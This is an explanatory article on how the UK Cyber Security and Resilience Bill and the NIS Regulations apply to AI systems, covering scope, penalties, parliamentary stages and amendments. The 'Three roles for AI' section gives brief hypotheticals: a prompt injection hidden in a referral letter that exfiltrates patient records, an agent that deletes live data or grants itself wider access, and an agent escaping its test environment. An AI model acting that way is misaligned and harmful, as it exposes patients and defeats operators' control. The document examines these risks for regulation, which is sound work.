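# How the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers AI systems, and how such a law can be drafted to cover them

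## The Bill and the rules it amends

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill is a proposed UK law to protect the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity, drinking water, hospitals and railways. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. Much of it amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). The Bill puts more organisations under those rules, widens the duty to report incidents, raises the penalties and gives ministers new powers. It contained nothing specific to artificial intelligence (AI) when it was introduced, but in October 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves through software tools.

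Whether the law covers a particular AI system depends mostly on provisions that do not mention AI, many of which date from 2018.

### What the NIS Regulations require

The UK made the NIS Regulations to implement an EU directive and kept them after leaving the EU. The EU has since replaced that directive with a broader one, NIS2, which entered into force on 16 January 2023 (Mayer Brown, 2025). NIS2 does not bind the UK, and the Bill separately amends the NIS Regulations.

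The Regulations place duties on two groups. Operators of essential services are organisations above a set size that provide energy, transport, health care, drinking water or certain internet infrastructure, such as the domain name system. A water company, for instance, is covered if it supplies 200,000 people or more. Relevant digital service providers run online marketplaces, search engines or cloud computing services, and the Regulations exempt the smallest of them. The Regulations place no duties on other organisations, however much damage a failure of their systems might do.

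The law protects the "network and information system" on which the service depends. The definition covers electronic communications networks, devices that process digital data automatically under the control of a program, and the data that those networks and devices store, process or transmit in order to operate. It does not distinguish between kinds of program. An AI model running on a hospital's servers is software on a device that processes data, so it is hard to see how it could fall outside the definition. "Security" means the ability of such a system to resist, at a given level of confidence, any action that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the related services.

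The central duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical and organisational measures to manage the risks to those systems, and further measures to prevent incidents and limit their effects. The Regulations contain no list of approved controls, so an operator has to judge its own risks, choose its measures and be ready to defend the choice. It must also have regard to the state of the art, so protection that was adequate in 2018 can become inadequate even if the text does not change. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security, publishes a Cyber Assessment Framework that regulators use to assess whether operators meet these duties. The framework describes outcomes, such as the organisation controlling who can reach its systems, and leaves open how to achieve them.

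Under the 2018 rules, operators must also report any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of the essential service, judged by how many users lose service, for how long and over what area. They have 72 hours from becoming aware of the incident to report it. The Bill adds an earlier notice, due within 24 hours, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *UK businesses to face new cybersecurity duties, increased oversight in bill* (2025). The Bill also widens what counts as an incident.

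Twelve regulators enforce the regime, divided by sector and in some cases by nation. Ofcom, for example, covers internet infrastructure, and the Information Commissioner covers digital services. The regulators can demand information from organisations, inspect them, order them to fix failings and fine them. With so many regulators interpreting the same broad duty, it is hard to apply it consistently. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the trade association ADS, describes the Technology Secretary's new oversight role under the Bill as an attempt to improve consistency. The Bill also lets regulators recover the full cost of their NIS work and clarifies what information they can share with other public bodies.

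### Penalties

Under the 2018 rules, the maximum fine is £17 million. A regulator can impose it only for a material breach that created, or could have created, a significant risk to the service. Other material breaches carry fines of up to £8.5 million, and minor ones up to £1 million.

The November 2025 print of the Bill (Bill 329) ties maximum penalties to turnover, in two bands. The higher maximum is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and applies to failures such as neglecting the security duty or not reporting an incident. The standard maximum is £10 million or 2%, whichever is greater, and applies to lesser failures such as not registering with the regulator. Disobeying a national security direction has a separate maximum of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover.

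For a company with a worldwide turnover of £2 billion, the maximum fine for a serious security failure would rise from £17 million to £80 million, and the company could be fined up to £200 million for ignoring a direction. The maximum for a serious security failure would stay at £17 million for operators with a turnover of £425 million or less, because 4% of their turnover does not exceed £17 million. Only organisations that the regime regulates can be fined for breaching its security and reporting duties. An AI developer (a company that trains AI models) outside the regulated categories cannot be fined under those duties, regardless of its size or what its model has done.

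### What the Bill adds

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) explain the Bill part by part. They help readers follow the drafting, but they are not part of the Bill and Parliament has not endorsed them.

Part 2 amends the NIS Regulations, and its largest change is to extend them to four more kinds of organisation. The minister explained three of these at the Lords second reading, according to Westminster Brief's copy of the debate. Data centres above a threshold become essential services in their own right. Large load controllers manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. For example, a firm might remotely schedule charging for a large number of electric cars, and an intruder who switched them all on together could unbalance the grid. Managed service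 providers run or support other organisations' IT under contract, and the Bill covers the large and medium ones. The minister argued for including them because their deep access to customers' systems makes them an attractive way in for attackers.

The fourth category is the critical supplier, which a regulator designates individually because its failure could seriously disrupt a regulated service. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that Ian Murray, then Minister for Digital Government and Data, opened the Commons second reading with an example of why this category might be needed. On 3 June 2024, criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several hospitals in south-east London, and the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. The attack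 began at Synnovis rather than in the hospitals' own systems, and a law that regulates only hospitals can reach such a supplier only through the hospitals' contracts with it.

Part 3 lets the Secretary of State make regulations on the security and resilience of network and information systems, publish a statement of strategic priorities for the regulators, and issue codes of practice for the organisations they supervise. These are delegated powers, which means Parliament passes the general authority now and ministers fill in the rules later. Much of the argument about AI is over how far to rely on them. A minister can answer almost any proposal for an AI-specific clause by saying that regulations or a code could deal with the matter when the need is clearer. That is a fair point about a fast-moving technology, but it also means that MPs and peers must approve a power without seeing the rule,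 and that nobody is obliged to write one.

Peers objected to the breadth of some of these powers for reasons unrelated to AI. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains a typical example, on clause 37 of the Lords print, HL Bill 32. The clause concerns codes of practice, and one subsection would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change, and so potentially weaken, the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that a code must go through. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed deleting the subsection, following a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines delegated powers.

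Under Part 4, if a threat to network and information systems endangers national security, the Secretary of State can order a regulated organisation to take specified steps, or direct a regulator in how it carries out its work. These national security directions are for emergencies and individual cases, unlike the standing duties in Part 2, so the penalty for disobeying them is much higher.

### Passage through Parliament

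Ministers announced the Bill in the King's Speech of July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Policy Statement* (2025) set out most of the policy in April 2025. The Bill took nearly a year to pass through both Houses after it was introduced.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Introduction in the Commons (Bill 329) |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading, the debate on the Bill's principles |
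| February 2026 | Public bill committee, where a small group of MPs goes through the text; amended print on 25 February (Bill 385) |
| 14 May 2026 | Reintroduction in the new parliamentary session (Bill 002) |
| 16 June 2026 | Remaining Commons stages |
| 17 June 2026 | Arrival in the Lords (HL Bill 32) |
| 14 July 2026 | Lords second reading |
| From 1 September 2026 | Grand Committee, where peers examine the text away from the main chamber |
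| 26 October 2026 | Lords report stage |
| 2 November 2026 | Lords third reading |

The publications list for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows four prints up to September 2026. Clause numbers can shift from one print to the next, so a clause number is of little use without its print. When MPs in committee debated "clause 15", on incident reporting, they meant clause 15 of Bill 329, and clause 15 of a later print may be different. The same list includes a document that shows the 2018 Regulations with the Bill's changes marked up. It is much easier to work out what a duty would require from that document than from the Bill, which consists largely of instructions to delete and insert words.

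The government comfortably defended its text in the Commons. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three amendments on 16 June, including one that would have made the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology. MPs rejected that amendment by 255 votes to 77.

The Bill then grew in the Lords. In late August the government proposed further measures, including a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*. On 19 October it tabled the AI amendment and a restriction on sharing information abroad. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the restriction would limit sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland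 and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The AI clause arrived a week before the Lords report stage, after both the Commons and the Grand Committee had finished examining the Bill in detail. The Lords Constitution Committee was still corresponding with the minister about the Bill, and its page for UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists letters of 20, 22 and 30 October, the last of them three days before third reading.

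The Bill had not received Royal Assent, which would make it an Act, when the Lords finished with it on 2 November 2026. The Lords had amended the Bill, so it had to return to the Commons, where it started, for MPs to consider the changes. Both Houses must agree on one text before the King can assent. Readers can check Parliament's page for the Bill to see whether it has received Royal Assent before relying on any clause as law.

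Even then, most of the new duties will not apply at once. Mayer Brown explained when the Bill was introduced that some provisions take effect on the day of Royal Assent or two months later, while others, including the detailed requirements on managing risk, come in later stages. The current NIS Regulations are still the starting point for working out what an organisation must do today.

In July 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the Bill, and shared out its work (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). AI policy and dealings with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, went to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also works from there (Privacy Laws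 & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026). Cyber security seems to have gone to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), whose name was on the government's cyber security newsletter by mid-September (DCMS, 2026). Baroness Lloyd of Effra, as minister for space, cyber and regulatory reform, remained in charge of the Bill in the Lords.

The reshuffle does not end the Bill's powers, because "the Secretary of State" in UK statutes means any of the secretaries of state. It matters more to anyone trying to influence or interpret the AI provisions, because the officials who know about AI and those who run the NIS regime now answer to different ministers.

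### Three roles for AI

Under a law of this kind, AI can be the attacker's tool, the target of an attack, or itself the cause of an incident. People who argue about whether the Bill "covers AI" often have different roles in mind. The answer varies considerably between these roles, even within a single hospital trust.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to find a flaw in the trust's remote-access software and write code that exploits it, then lock the patient records and demand a ransom. The existing rules cover this incident without amendment, because they apply whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code. However, attackers' use of AI changes how much protection is enough. If they can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within hours, a trust that installs security updates once a month may no longer be taking proportionate measures. The general duty and a code of practice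 can both accommodate this change, but regulators have to notice it and tell operators what they now expect.

Now suppose the trust runs an AI system that reads referral letters and books appointments. Someone hides an instruction in a letter, the system follows it as if the trust had given it, and patient records go to an outside address. The AI is the target of this attack, as it is when an attacker corrupts a model's training data or steals the model. If the system runs on the trust's own machines, the security duty applies to it as it does to any other software. If it runs on an AI developer's servers and the trust only sends queries, the trust still has to manage the risk, but it can't inspect or repair the system, and the developer may owe no duty under the regime.

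Finally, AI can cause an incident without an attacker. Suppose the trust tells an AI agent to clear duplicate entries from the booking system, and the agent deletes the live waiting list or grants itself wider access to finish the job. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in August 2026 that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity and that the risk increases with their autonomy (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). It urged organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* summarises similar joint guidance from the Centre and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US. Agents bring many familiar risks, such as poor access control and weak links in the supply chain. They also add some new ones, because they can interpret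 an instruction in an unexpected way and it may be harder to find out when and how something went wrong.

The existing definitions can be read to cover incidents caused by AI. An AI system that deletes a waiting list compromises the availability of data, and the definition of security refers to "any action" with such an effect, whether or not it is hostile. The definitions work less well when an agent is no longer under its operator's control but has not yet disrupted anything. Under the 2018 test, this would not be reportable because it has had no significant impact on the service, although the regulator would surely want to know about it.

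AI can also play different roles in the same event for different organisations. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment at a software company and breaks into the hospital trust's network, the company has an incident caused by AI, while the trust sees an intrusion much like any other. The trust may be the only one of the two with a duty to report, even though it knows far less about what happened.

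In February 2026 the government declined to draw such distinctions in the Bill. Responding in committee to amendments on AI and incident reporting, the minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and argued that naming AI would place "an undue priority on one category or source of risk" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). This argument is persuasive when AI is the attacker's tool, because the hospital needs to keep ransomware out whoever or whatever wrote it. It is much less persuasive when AI causes the incident, because the worrying event is the loss of control itself, and a rule triggered only by damage will apply late.

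By the autumn, ministers were making that second point themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) listed AI-enabled attacks among the threats to businesses and public institutions, and separately discussed serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agents and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. The amendment followed a week later and left much of the detail to regulations and consultation.

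## Deciding whether an AI system or its maker is regulated

The NIS Regulations place duties on organisations, so they cover an AI system only through an organisation that runs, uses, houses or supplies it. A hospital can be fully responsible for the security of a diagnostic model while the company that trained the model is not regulated. Anyone applying the law therefore has to check separately whether the user and the maker are regulated.

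Ministers have deliberately kept the Bill's scope narrow. "We regulate only where we must," a minister told Parliament in a debate on the Bill, according to Westminster Brief. The tests for who is regulated are in clauses 3 to 12 of UK Parliament's first print of the Bill (Bill 329), and most work by inserting new definitions into the 2018 Regulations. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, so the final wording may differ from the first print.

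| Question | Key wording | Who has the duties if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does an operator of essential services rely on the system? | A listed service, above the threshold for that service | The operator |
| Does the system run in a large enough UK data centre? | "Rated IT load" of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW "on an enterprise basis" | The data centre's operator |
| Does someone sell it as a cloud computing service or search engine? | Access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" | The provider of the service |
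| Is the supplier a managed service provider? | "Ongoing management of information technology systems for the customer" | The managed service provider |
| Could a regulator designate the supplier as critical? | Direct supply to a regulated customer, and a risk of serious disruption | The supplier, once designated |

The other questions still apply after a yes to one of them, because several organisations can have duties over the same AI system, each for its own part.

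### Does an operator of essential services rely on the system?

Schedule 2 to the NIS Regulations lists the essential services and sets a threshold for each. An organisation that provides a listed service, depends on network and information systems to do so and meets the threshold becomes an operator automatically. A regulator can also designate an organisation below the threshold if an incident there would probably disrupt the service significantly. Clause 3 of the Bill adds that an operator can be established abroad.

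NHS hospital trusts in England are operators. Their security duty extends to the systems on which their health care relies, so whether an AI system is covered depends on what it does in the hospital. A model that sorts emergency patients by urgency is plainly covered. A text generator that helps the press office write its newsletter is not covered in itself, since patients would get the same care without it. It may still matter if it has a login to the network that carries patient records, because the trust has to manage the risks to that network and an intruder could use the login.

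A yes to this question puts no duty on the system's maker, which the trust can bind only by contract.

### Does it run in a data centre above the threshold?

Clause 4 makes a data centre an essential service if its rated IT load is at least 1 megawatt (MW). The threshold rises to 10 MW if the centre operates on an enterprise basis, meaning a person owns or manages it for their own undertaking and its "sole purpose" is to provide IT services for that undertaking. A centre of exactly 1 MW meets the lower threshold because the Bill's wording is "equal to or greater than", although the law firm Gowling WLG gives it as "more than 1MW".

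The rated IT load is the maximum electrical power available to the IT equipment in the building, excluding cooling. Suppose a company has a 12 MW grid connection and can supply 9 MW of that to its servers. If only the company uses the centre, it is under the threshold for single-user centres. If it rents out some of the racks, the 1 MW threshold applies instead and the company becomes an operator of essential services. These loads are not large for AI work. If a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kW, 1 MW can power about 100 such servers.

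This test is unclear in two respects. Under the Bill, a "structure" can be a group of structures, which makes it harder for an owner to avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into small buildings, but the Bill doesn't specify how close together the buildings must be. It is also unclear whether a company that uses its centre to answer paying customers' queries is still using it only for its own undertaking. The company would say that selling answers is its undertaking, but a regulator could reply that the centre is providing IT services to the customers. This question only matters for centres between 1 and 10 MW, because larger centres meet both thresholds.

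Regulation through a data centre covers only the service of providing a physical structure that houses IT equipment, along with its supporting infrastructure. That infrastructure consists of electricity, cooling and other environmental control, and whatever keeps the centre and its equipment secure and running. Gowling WLG reads the requirements as focusing on the operator's own networks and systems. The operator is responsible if an intruder gets into the cooling software and the servers overheat, if the power fails, or if someone steals a server.

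An AI model running in a data centre could write malicious code, misread X-rays or deceive its users without putting the centre's operator in breach, as long as the building, its power and its networks stayed secure. Ofcom, which would regulate data centres jointly with the Secretary of State, would have no obvious basis in clause 4 for requiring tests of the model.

Theft of a model is harder to classify. Stealing a storage drive from the building breaches the data centre's own security, but copying the same model over the internet with an engineer's stolen password may not involve anything that belongs to the data centre service. If the AI developer rents its space, the second kind of theft is a matter for the developer, and the landlord has no duty over it. If the developer owns the building, it is not clear how far a regulator could extend an investigation from the building's systems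 into the developer's.

### Is model access a cloud computing service, or a chatbot a search engine?

AI developers mostly sell access to their models over the internet. A customer's software sends a query to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. Of the three kinds of digital service that the regime covers (online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing), this is closest to cloud computing, which clause 7 redefines. A cloud computing service must enable access to a pool of shareable computing resources, "such as networks, servers, software and storage", that can expand and shrink automatically with demand. It must also meet these conditions:

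- customers can use it from any authorised location, on any capable device;
- the provider can supply it on demand and on a self-service basis;
- the pool of resources may be spread over two or more locations;
- the provider does not supply it solely for its own business;
- it is not a managed service.

Ordinary paid access to a model easily meets all five conditions. It is unclear whether it meets the opening words of the definition, because the customer may not be getting access to a pool of computing resources, but only to answers that the developer produces with one.

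The argument for coverage is that renting a model is no different from renting an accounts package online. The Bill lists software among the resources, and a model is software. The customer pays for what it uses, and the developer uses more servers as queries increase.

However, the customer only sends and receives text and controls nothing in the pool of computing resources. If that were enough to make a service a cloud computing service, nearly every website that runs on rented servers would be one, including search engines and marketplaces, and there would have been little reason to list those separately.

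The case for coverage looks stronger where a business builds its own product on the model. It looks stronger still where the business can store data with the developer or train its own version of the model there, because it is then buying computing capacity in a fairly ordinary sense. The case looks weaker for a member of the public typing questions into a chatbot. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, evidently thought the question was open. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes her proposal to add "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. She says in her explanatory statement that the amendment "probes" whether the definition includes large language models and chatbots; peers use probing amendments to make a minister explain the text. As law, it would have removed the doubt, but it would also have covered every medium or large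 provider of any AI product, including spam filters.

A chatbot fits the definition of a search engine only in part. The 2018 Regulations define a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns links to what it finds. The Bill does not change this definition. A chatbot that searches the web and lists its sources arguably meets it, even if most users never open the links, but one that answers from its training alone does not. If a search company puts AI answers at the top of its results page, the page is still part of a search engine.

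Even a provider that clearly sells cloud computing is exempt if it is a micro or small enterprise, which broadly means it has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Overseas providers can still be regulated. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the test is whether the entity provides the relevant services in the UK. A cloud provider with its principal office overseas must nominate a UK representative within three months.

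Clause 7 also leaves out providers that public authorities manage or control, unless the providers earn more than half their income commercially. Clause 9 does the same for managed services. The minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* that these managed service providers are left out because they already have to follow the government's cyber-security strategy. A publicly owned company that hosts an AI model for several hospitals could therefore be exempt, although the hospitals would still have their duties.

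### Is the supplier a managed service provider?

Clause 9 sets two conditions, and a service must meet both. The provider must have a contract for the ongoing management of the customer's IT systems, which can be support and maintenance, monitoring, active administration "or other activities". It must also do the work by connecting to, or otherwise accessing, systems the customer relies on, either remotely or on the customer's premises. The exemption for micro and small enterprises applies here too.

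AI agents complicate the first part more than the second. The Bill refers to the provider (P), or "a person acting on P's behalf", connecting to the customer's systems. A provider whose AI agent makes the connection probably meets this wording, even though the agent is not a person. When a firm's script logs in to a client's server at night, the firm has connected to the server, and the same should be true when the firm uses an agent.

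Most cases depend on the purpose of the contract. An agent that installs security updates and resets passwords manages IT systems, but one that logs in to the same network to process invoices only uses them. The invoice agent's supplier is probably not providing a managed service, even though it may hold equally dangerous access. If one agent does both jobs under one contract, the supplier is probably providing a managed service because of the first job, and the Bill gives no rule for separating the two. A developer that only licenses agent software for the customer to install and run is outside the definition because it does not connect to the customer's systems, though it may be covered if it provides continuing remote support.

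### Could a regulator designate it as a critical supplier?

A supplier that fits none of the other categories may still become a regulated person if a regulator designates it. Clause 12 requires that:

- the supplier provides goods or services "directly" to an operator of essential services, a relevant digital service provider or a managed service provider;
- it relies on network and information systems to do so;
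- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's regulated service, or the regulated services of the supplier's other customers;
- the disruption would be "likely to have a significant impact on the economy" or on daily life, in the whole UK or any part of it.

The regulator must consider whether the customer could get the service elsewhere, and the nature, scale and likely duration of the disruption. It must also consider whether the customer's own duties would manage the risk adequately, and whether another regulator already does. A hospital can't inspect a model on a developer's servers, which favours designating the developer. The case for designation is weaker when an energy firm could switch to a rival model within a day, or when the supplier provides a diagnostic model, which is already subject to medical device rules.

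Clause 12 has no exemption for small firms, so a regulator can designate a developer with 30 staff as a critical supplier. The clause also applies to suppliers established abroad and to supplies made outside the UK. Before designating a supplier, the regulator must give notice with reasons, consult, and hear the supplier's case. It never has to designate anyone, and a supplier has no duties as a critical supplier until it does.

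A regulator may not designate a company for a service that already makes it a relevant digital service provider or managed service provider. Whether access to a model counts as a cloud computing service is unsettled, so a large developer could resist designation by arguing that it does. The developer would then have accepted the duties of a cloud provider.

Clause 12 also concerns only incidents that affect the supplier's systems. It suits cases where a developer's servers might fail or an attacker might tamper with its model, but it fits poorly where a model gives bad advice while everything around it works as designed.

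### Four cases

| Question | Hospital using a diagnostic model | Company's own 60 MW training site | Foreign developer selling model access to an energy firm | Managed service provider running AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator relies on it? | Yes, the hospital trust | Only because the site is itself a data centre | Yes, the energy firm, if above its threshold | Yes, where a client is an operator |
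| Data centre above threshold? | Not a small server room; perhaps the supplier's host | Yes | No, if the servers are abroad | Perhaps the host of the agents' model |
| Cloud service or search engine? | **Unsettled** if the supplier offers the model online | No, for training | **Unsettled**, probably yes | No, the definition excludes managed services |
| Managed service? | Probably, if the supplier maintains it remotely | No | No, for model access alone | Yes, if the firm is medium or large |
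| Possible critical supplier? | Yes, if enough care depends on it | No, it supplies nobody | Yes, unless already regulated as a cloud provider | The model's developer, or a firm too small to be regulated already |

A hospital trust buys a model that marks possible tumours on scans and installs it on its own servers. The trust is responsible for the model as an operator. Its server room may have a rated load of 200 kW, well under the 10 MW threshold, but that hardly matters because the trust is already regulated for its health care.

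Whether the supplier is regulated depends partly on how it supports the product. If its engineers connect to the hospital's servers to monitor and update the software under a continuing contract, it provides a managed service on a plain reading of clause 9, provided that looking after one application counts as managing IT systems. If it hosts the model itself and hospitals send it scans, the question is instead whether it provides a cloud computing service. A supplier that does neither could still be designated as critical. The case for designation would be weak if one hospital used the model and could return to reading scans unaided, but much stronger if thirty hospitals had cut their radiology staff in reliance on it.

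If the supplier has no model of its own and passes each scan to a large AI developer, the health authorities cannot designate the developer, because it does not supply the hospital directly. The Information Commission, the successor to the Information Commissioner, regulates cloud and managed service providers. It could designate the developer as a critical supplier to the hospital's supplier, but only if the hospital's supplier is one of these providers.

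A company that builds a 60 MW data centre in the UK and uses it only to train its own models is an operator of essential services, because 60 MW is far above the threshold for enterprise data centres. Within three months it must give the regulators its name, address, directors and contact details. It then has to protect the building, the power, the cooling and the networks that support them.

Of the four cases, this is the one where "regulated" is most likely to mislead, because the model the company trains there is outside the regime, however capable it is. The company supplies no one from this site, so it provides no cloud or managed service and has no customer through whom a regulator could designate it. If it trained the same model in another country, it would have no duties, because clause 4 covers only data centre services in the UK. If it rented the 60 MW from a specialist landlord,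 the landlord would ordinarily be the operator and the AI developer would have no duties as a tenant.

An energy firm might use an overseas developer's model to schedule the charging of its customers' electric cars. Under clause 6, the firm is a large load controller if it has potential control over at least 300 MW, counting the maximum flow into the appliances plus the maximum flow out of them. It reaches that threshold at about 43,000 home chargers if each draws 7 kW and cannot feed power back. Once it does, the firm must manage the risk that the model fails or that someone tampers with it.

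The developer has no UK building, but that would not exempt it from regulation if model access counts as a cloud computing service. If model access does not count, the electricity regulators could consider designating the developer, since it supplies the firm directly. If the firm instead bought the model through a cloud company's platform, the developer would be an indirect supplier to the firm. Only the Information Commission could then designate the developer, as a supplier to the cloud company.

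A provision in clause 6 that does not mention AI could also cover this developer. An intermediary that sends control signals to appliances on a load controller's behalf is itself a load controller if it can adjust those signals and has the controller's permission to do so. A developer may well meet this test if it hosts an agent that signals the chargers directly and changes the signals as prices move. It would then be an operator of essential services in its own right if the load it manages reaches 300 MW. A developer whose model returns a timetable for the firm to carry out does not meet the test.

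Two late government changes also matter for foreign developers, whatever their category. The possible ban on risky vendors could stop the energy firm from using a supplier that has no duties of its own. The October clause on AI agents may go further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, including by inspecting them and testing their platforms.

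**The managed service provider.** A firm with 400 staff uses AI agents to monitor clients' networks, install updates and close suspicious accounts. This is the clearest of the four cases: the firm is regulated, and clause 10 requires it to manage the risks to the systems "on which it relies for the purpose of providing managed services", which include the agents. A client that is an operator has its own duty over the same agents. The Information Commission could also designate the developer of the underlying model, because the developer supplies a managed service provider directly.

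If the firm instead has 30 staff and a turnover of £6 million, it is a small enterprise and exempt, even though its agents may hold administrator access to hundreds of networks. Headcount was a reasonable guide to how many clients a firm could serve, but it is less reliable now that agents do much of the work. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records MPs debating an amendment that would have capped the number of customers a managed service provider could serve within a sector. The amendment applied only to providers already in the regime, so the 30-person firm would still have been exempt.

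A regulator could designate that firm as a critical supplier, but someone would have to notice it first.

### Amendments that would move the boundaries

Several peers tried to change these answers in Grand Committee in September 2026. Kidron proposed that a data centre of any size should meet the threshold if Ofcom thought an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. Ofcom would look in particular at the centre's "customer base and level of interconnection with essential services". A 600-kilowatt centre that hosted dispatch software for several ambulance services would be an obvious candidate.

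Her argument is sound, because megawatts measure how much computing a building can hold, not who depends on it. But the amendment would have added less than it seems to, because the existing power to designate operators below the threshold would extend to data centres. Clause 13 of the Bill expressly provides for operators designated that way. The amendment's main benefit would have been a test that directs the regulator's attention to the data centre's customers.

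Kidron also wanted to lift the small-firm exemption where a provider's service posed a risk "disproportionate to the size of the person". The Information Commission could make that decision for both digital and managed services, and the AI Security Institute could also make it for digital services. This would directly address the case of the 30-person firm and its agents. It would also give the Institute, which has no regulatory powers over AI developers, a say in who is regulated. However, a small firm could no longer tell from its own accounts whether the law applied to it.

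Lord Birt's amendments would have reached more companies than any of these. They would have added "software or a digital platform" to the list of digital services, and included anyone who "creates software for distribution". Under that wording, a medium or large AI developer that releases a model for others to run would be regulated, with no need to argue about pools of computing resources. Most of the software industry would also be regulated, and a regulator would have to supervise all of those companies.

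In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed that a critical supplier could supply a regulated customer "directly or through one or more intermediaries", so long as the customer "materially depends" on what it supplies. This would remove the oddity in the hospital case, where the developer's exposure depends on the status of the company in between. It also fits the way organisations buy AI, often inside another company's product. The proposal would be difficult to apply in practice because hospitals frequently don't know which model is inside the software they buy, and a developer may not know that a hospital is at the end of the chain. Regulators would need good information about both before they could use the power fairly.

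One amendment went the other way. Clement-Jones proposed to narrow "managed service" by excluding advice, software support and help desks that involve no privileged access to the customer's systems. Privileged access would mean the ability to change their configuration, install software on them or exercise administrative control. (Baroness Neville-Jones also proposed narrowing amendments, but hers concerned the definition of an incident.)

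This is quite a good dividing line for AI agents. It would cover an agent that resets a password but not a help-desk chatbot that explains how to reset one, though it would miss some services that can do harm just by reading data. For example, an AI support agent that can open every patient record but change no settings has no privileged access under this wording, yet an attacker who took it over could copy the records.

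Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, where a single objection stops an amendment, so they normally withdraw proposals like these after the minister replies. UK Parliament's list of amendments for 4 September starts at clause 37, so the committee had finished clauses 4 to 12 by then. The government's own additions in October covered other subjects.

After the Bill left the Lords, the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers on 16 November to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation" and to give regulators enough resources to enforce it, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The Conservative peers Viscount Camrose and Lord Markham had earlier proposed a more modest step in Grand Committee, which would have required ministers to assess, within a year of the Act passing, which other strategically important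 organisations the NIS Regulations should cover. An AI developer could be a candidate under that test if much of the economy depended on it, even if it neither owned a data centre nor counted as a cloud provider.

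## Whether to name AI in the law, and how to define it

Clauses 3 to 12 set out who has duties without mentioning AI. For most of 2026, ministers wanted the rest of the Bill to be technology-neutral too, so that an organisation's duties would not depend on the technology it uses. Kanishka Narayan defended this approach in committee on 5 February, eight months before the government tabled its clause on AI agents.

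His February argument holds better for some of the Bill's duties than for others. Drafters therefore have to decide whether each duty needs to mention AI before they define the term.

### The case for neutral drafting

A duty to protect a hospital's services covers ransomware, botched software updates and faulty AI models. It makes little difference to the people who depend on the hospital which of these closes it. Wording that does not name AI also means that a regulator does not have to prove that scheduling software is AI before requiring the hospital to secure it.

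Baroness Lloyd of Effra relied on this approach in a written answer of 17 February, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She wrote that the Bill does not specifically cover language models or AI companies, but that an organisation it does cover must manage the risks that hackers pose to its AI. She gave the example of language models in the everyday software that hospital staff use. Her reading of the Bill is generous for tools that patient care does not depend on, unless those tools share a network or a login with systems that patient care does depend on.

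Definitions of technology also go out of date, and Parliament seldom updates them. In UK Parliament's transcript of the Commons second reading, Ian Murray points out that nobody had updated the NIS Regulations since they came in seven years earlier. A 2018 definition of AI would probably have been written for image classifiers and recommendation engines, and lawyers might now be arguing over whether it covered a language model that runs commands. The neutral definition of a network and information system covers such a model without amendment.

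According to TheyWorkForYou, Narayan told the committee that the Bill did not specify any risk factors for incident reports, so adding AI would put one source of risk ahead of the rest. For example, if the reporting form has three questions about machine learning and none about forgotten remote-access accounts, a water company's five-person security team will sensibly spend its time on machine learning, even if attackers are more likely to get in through the forgotten accounts.

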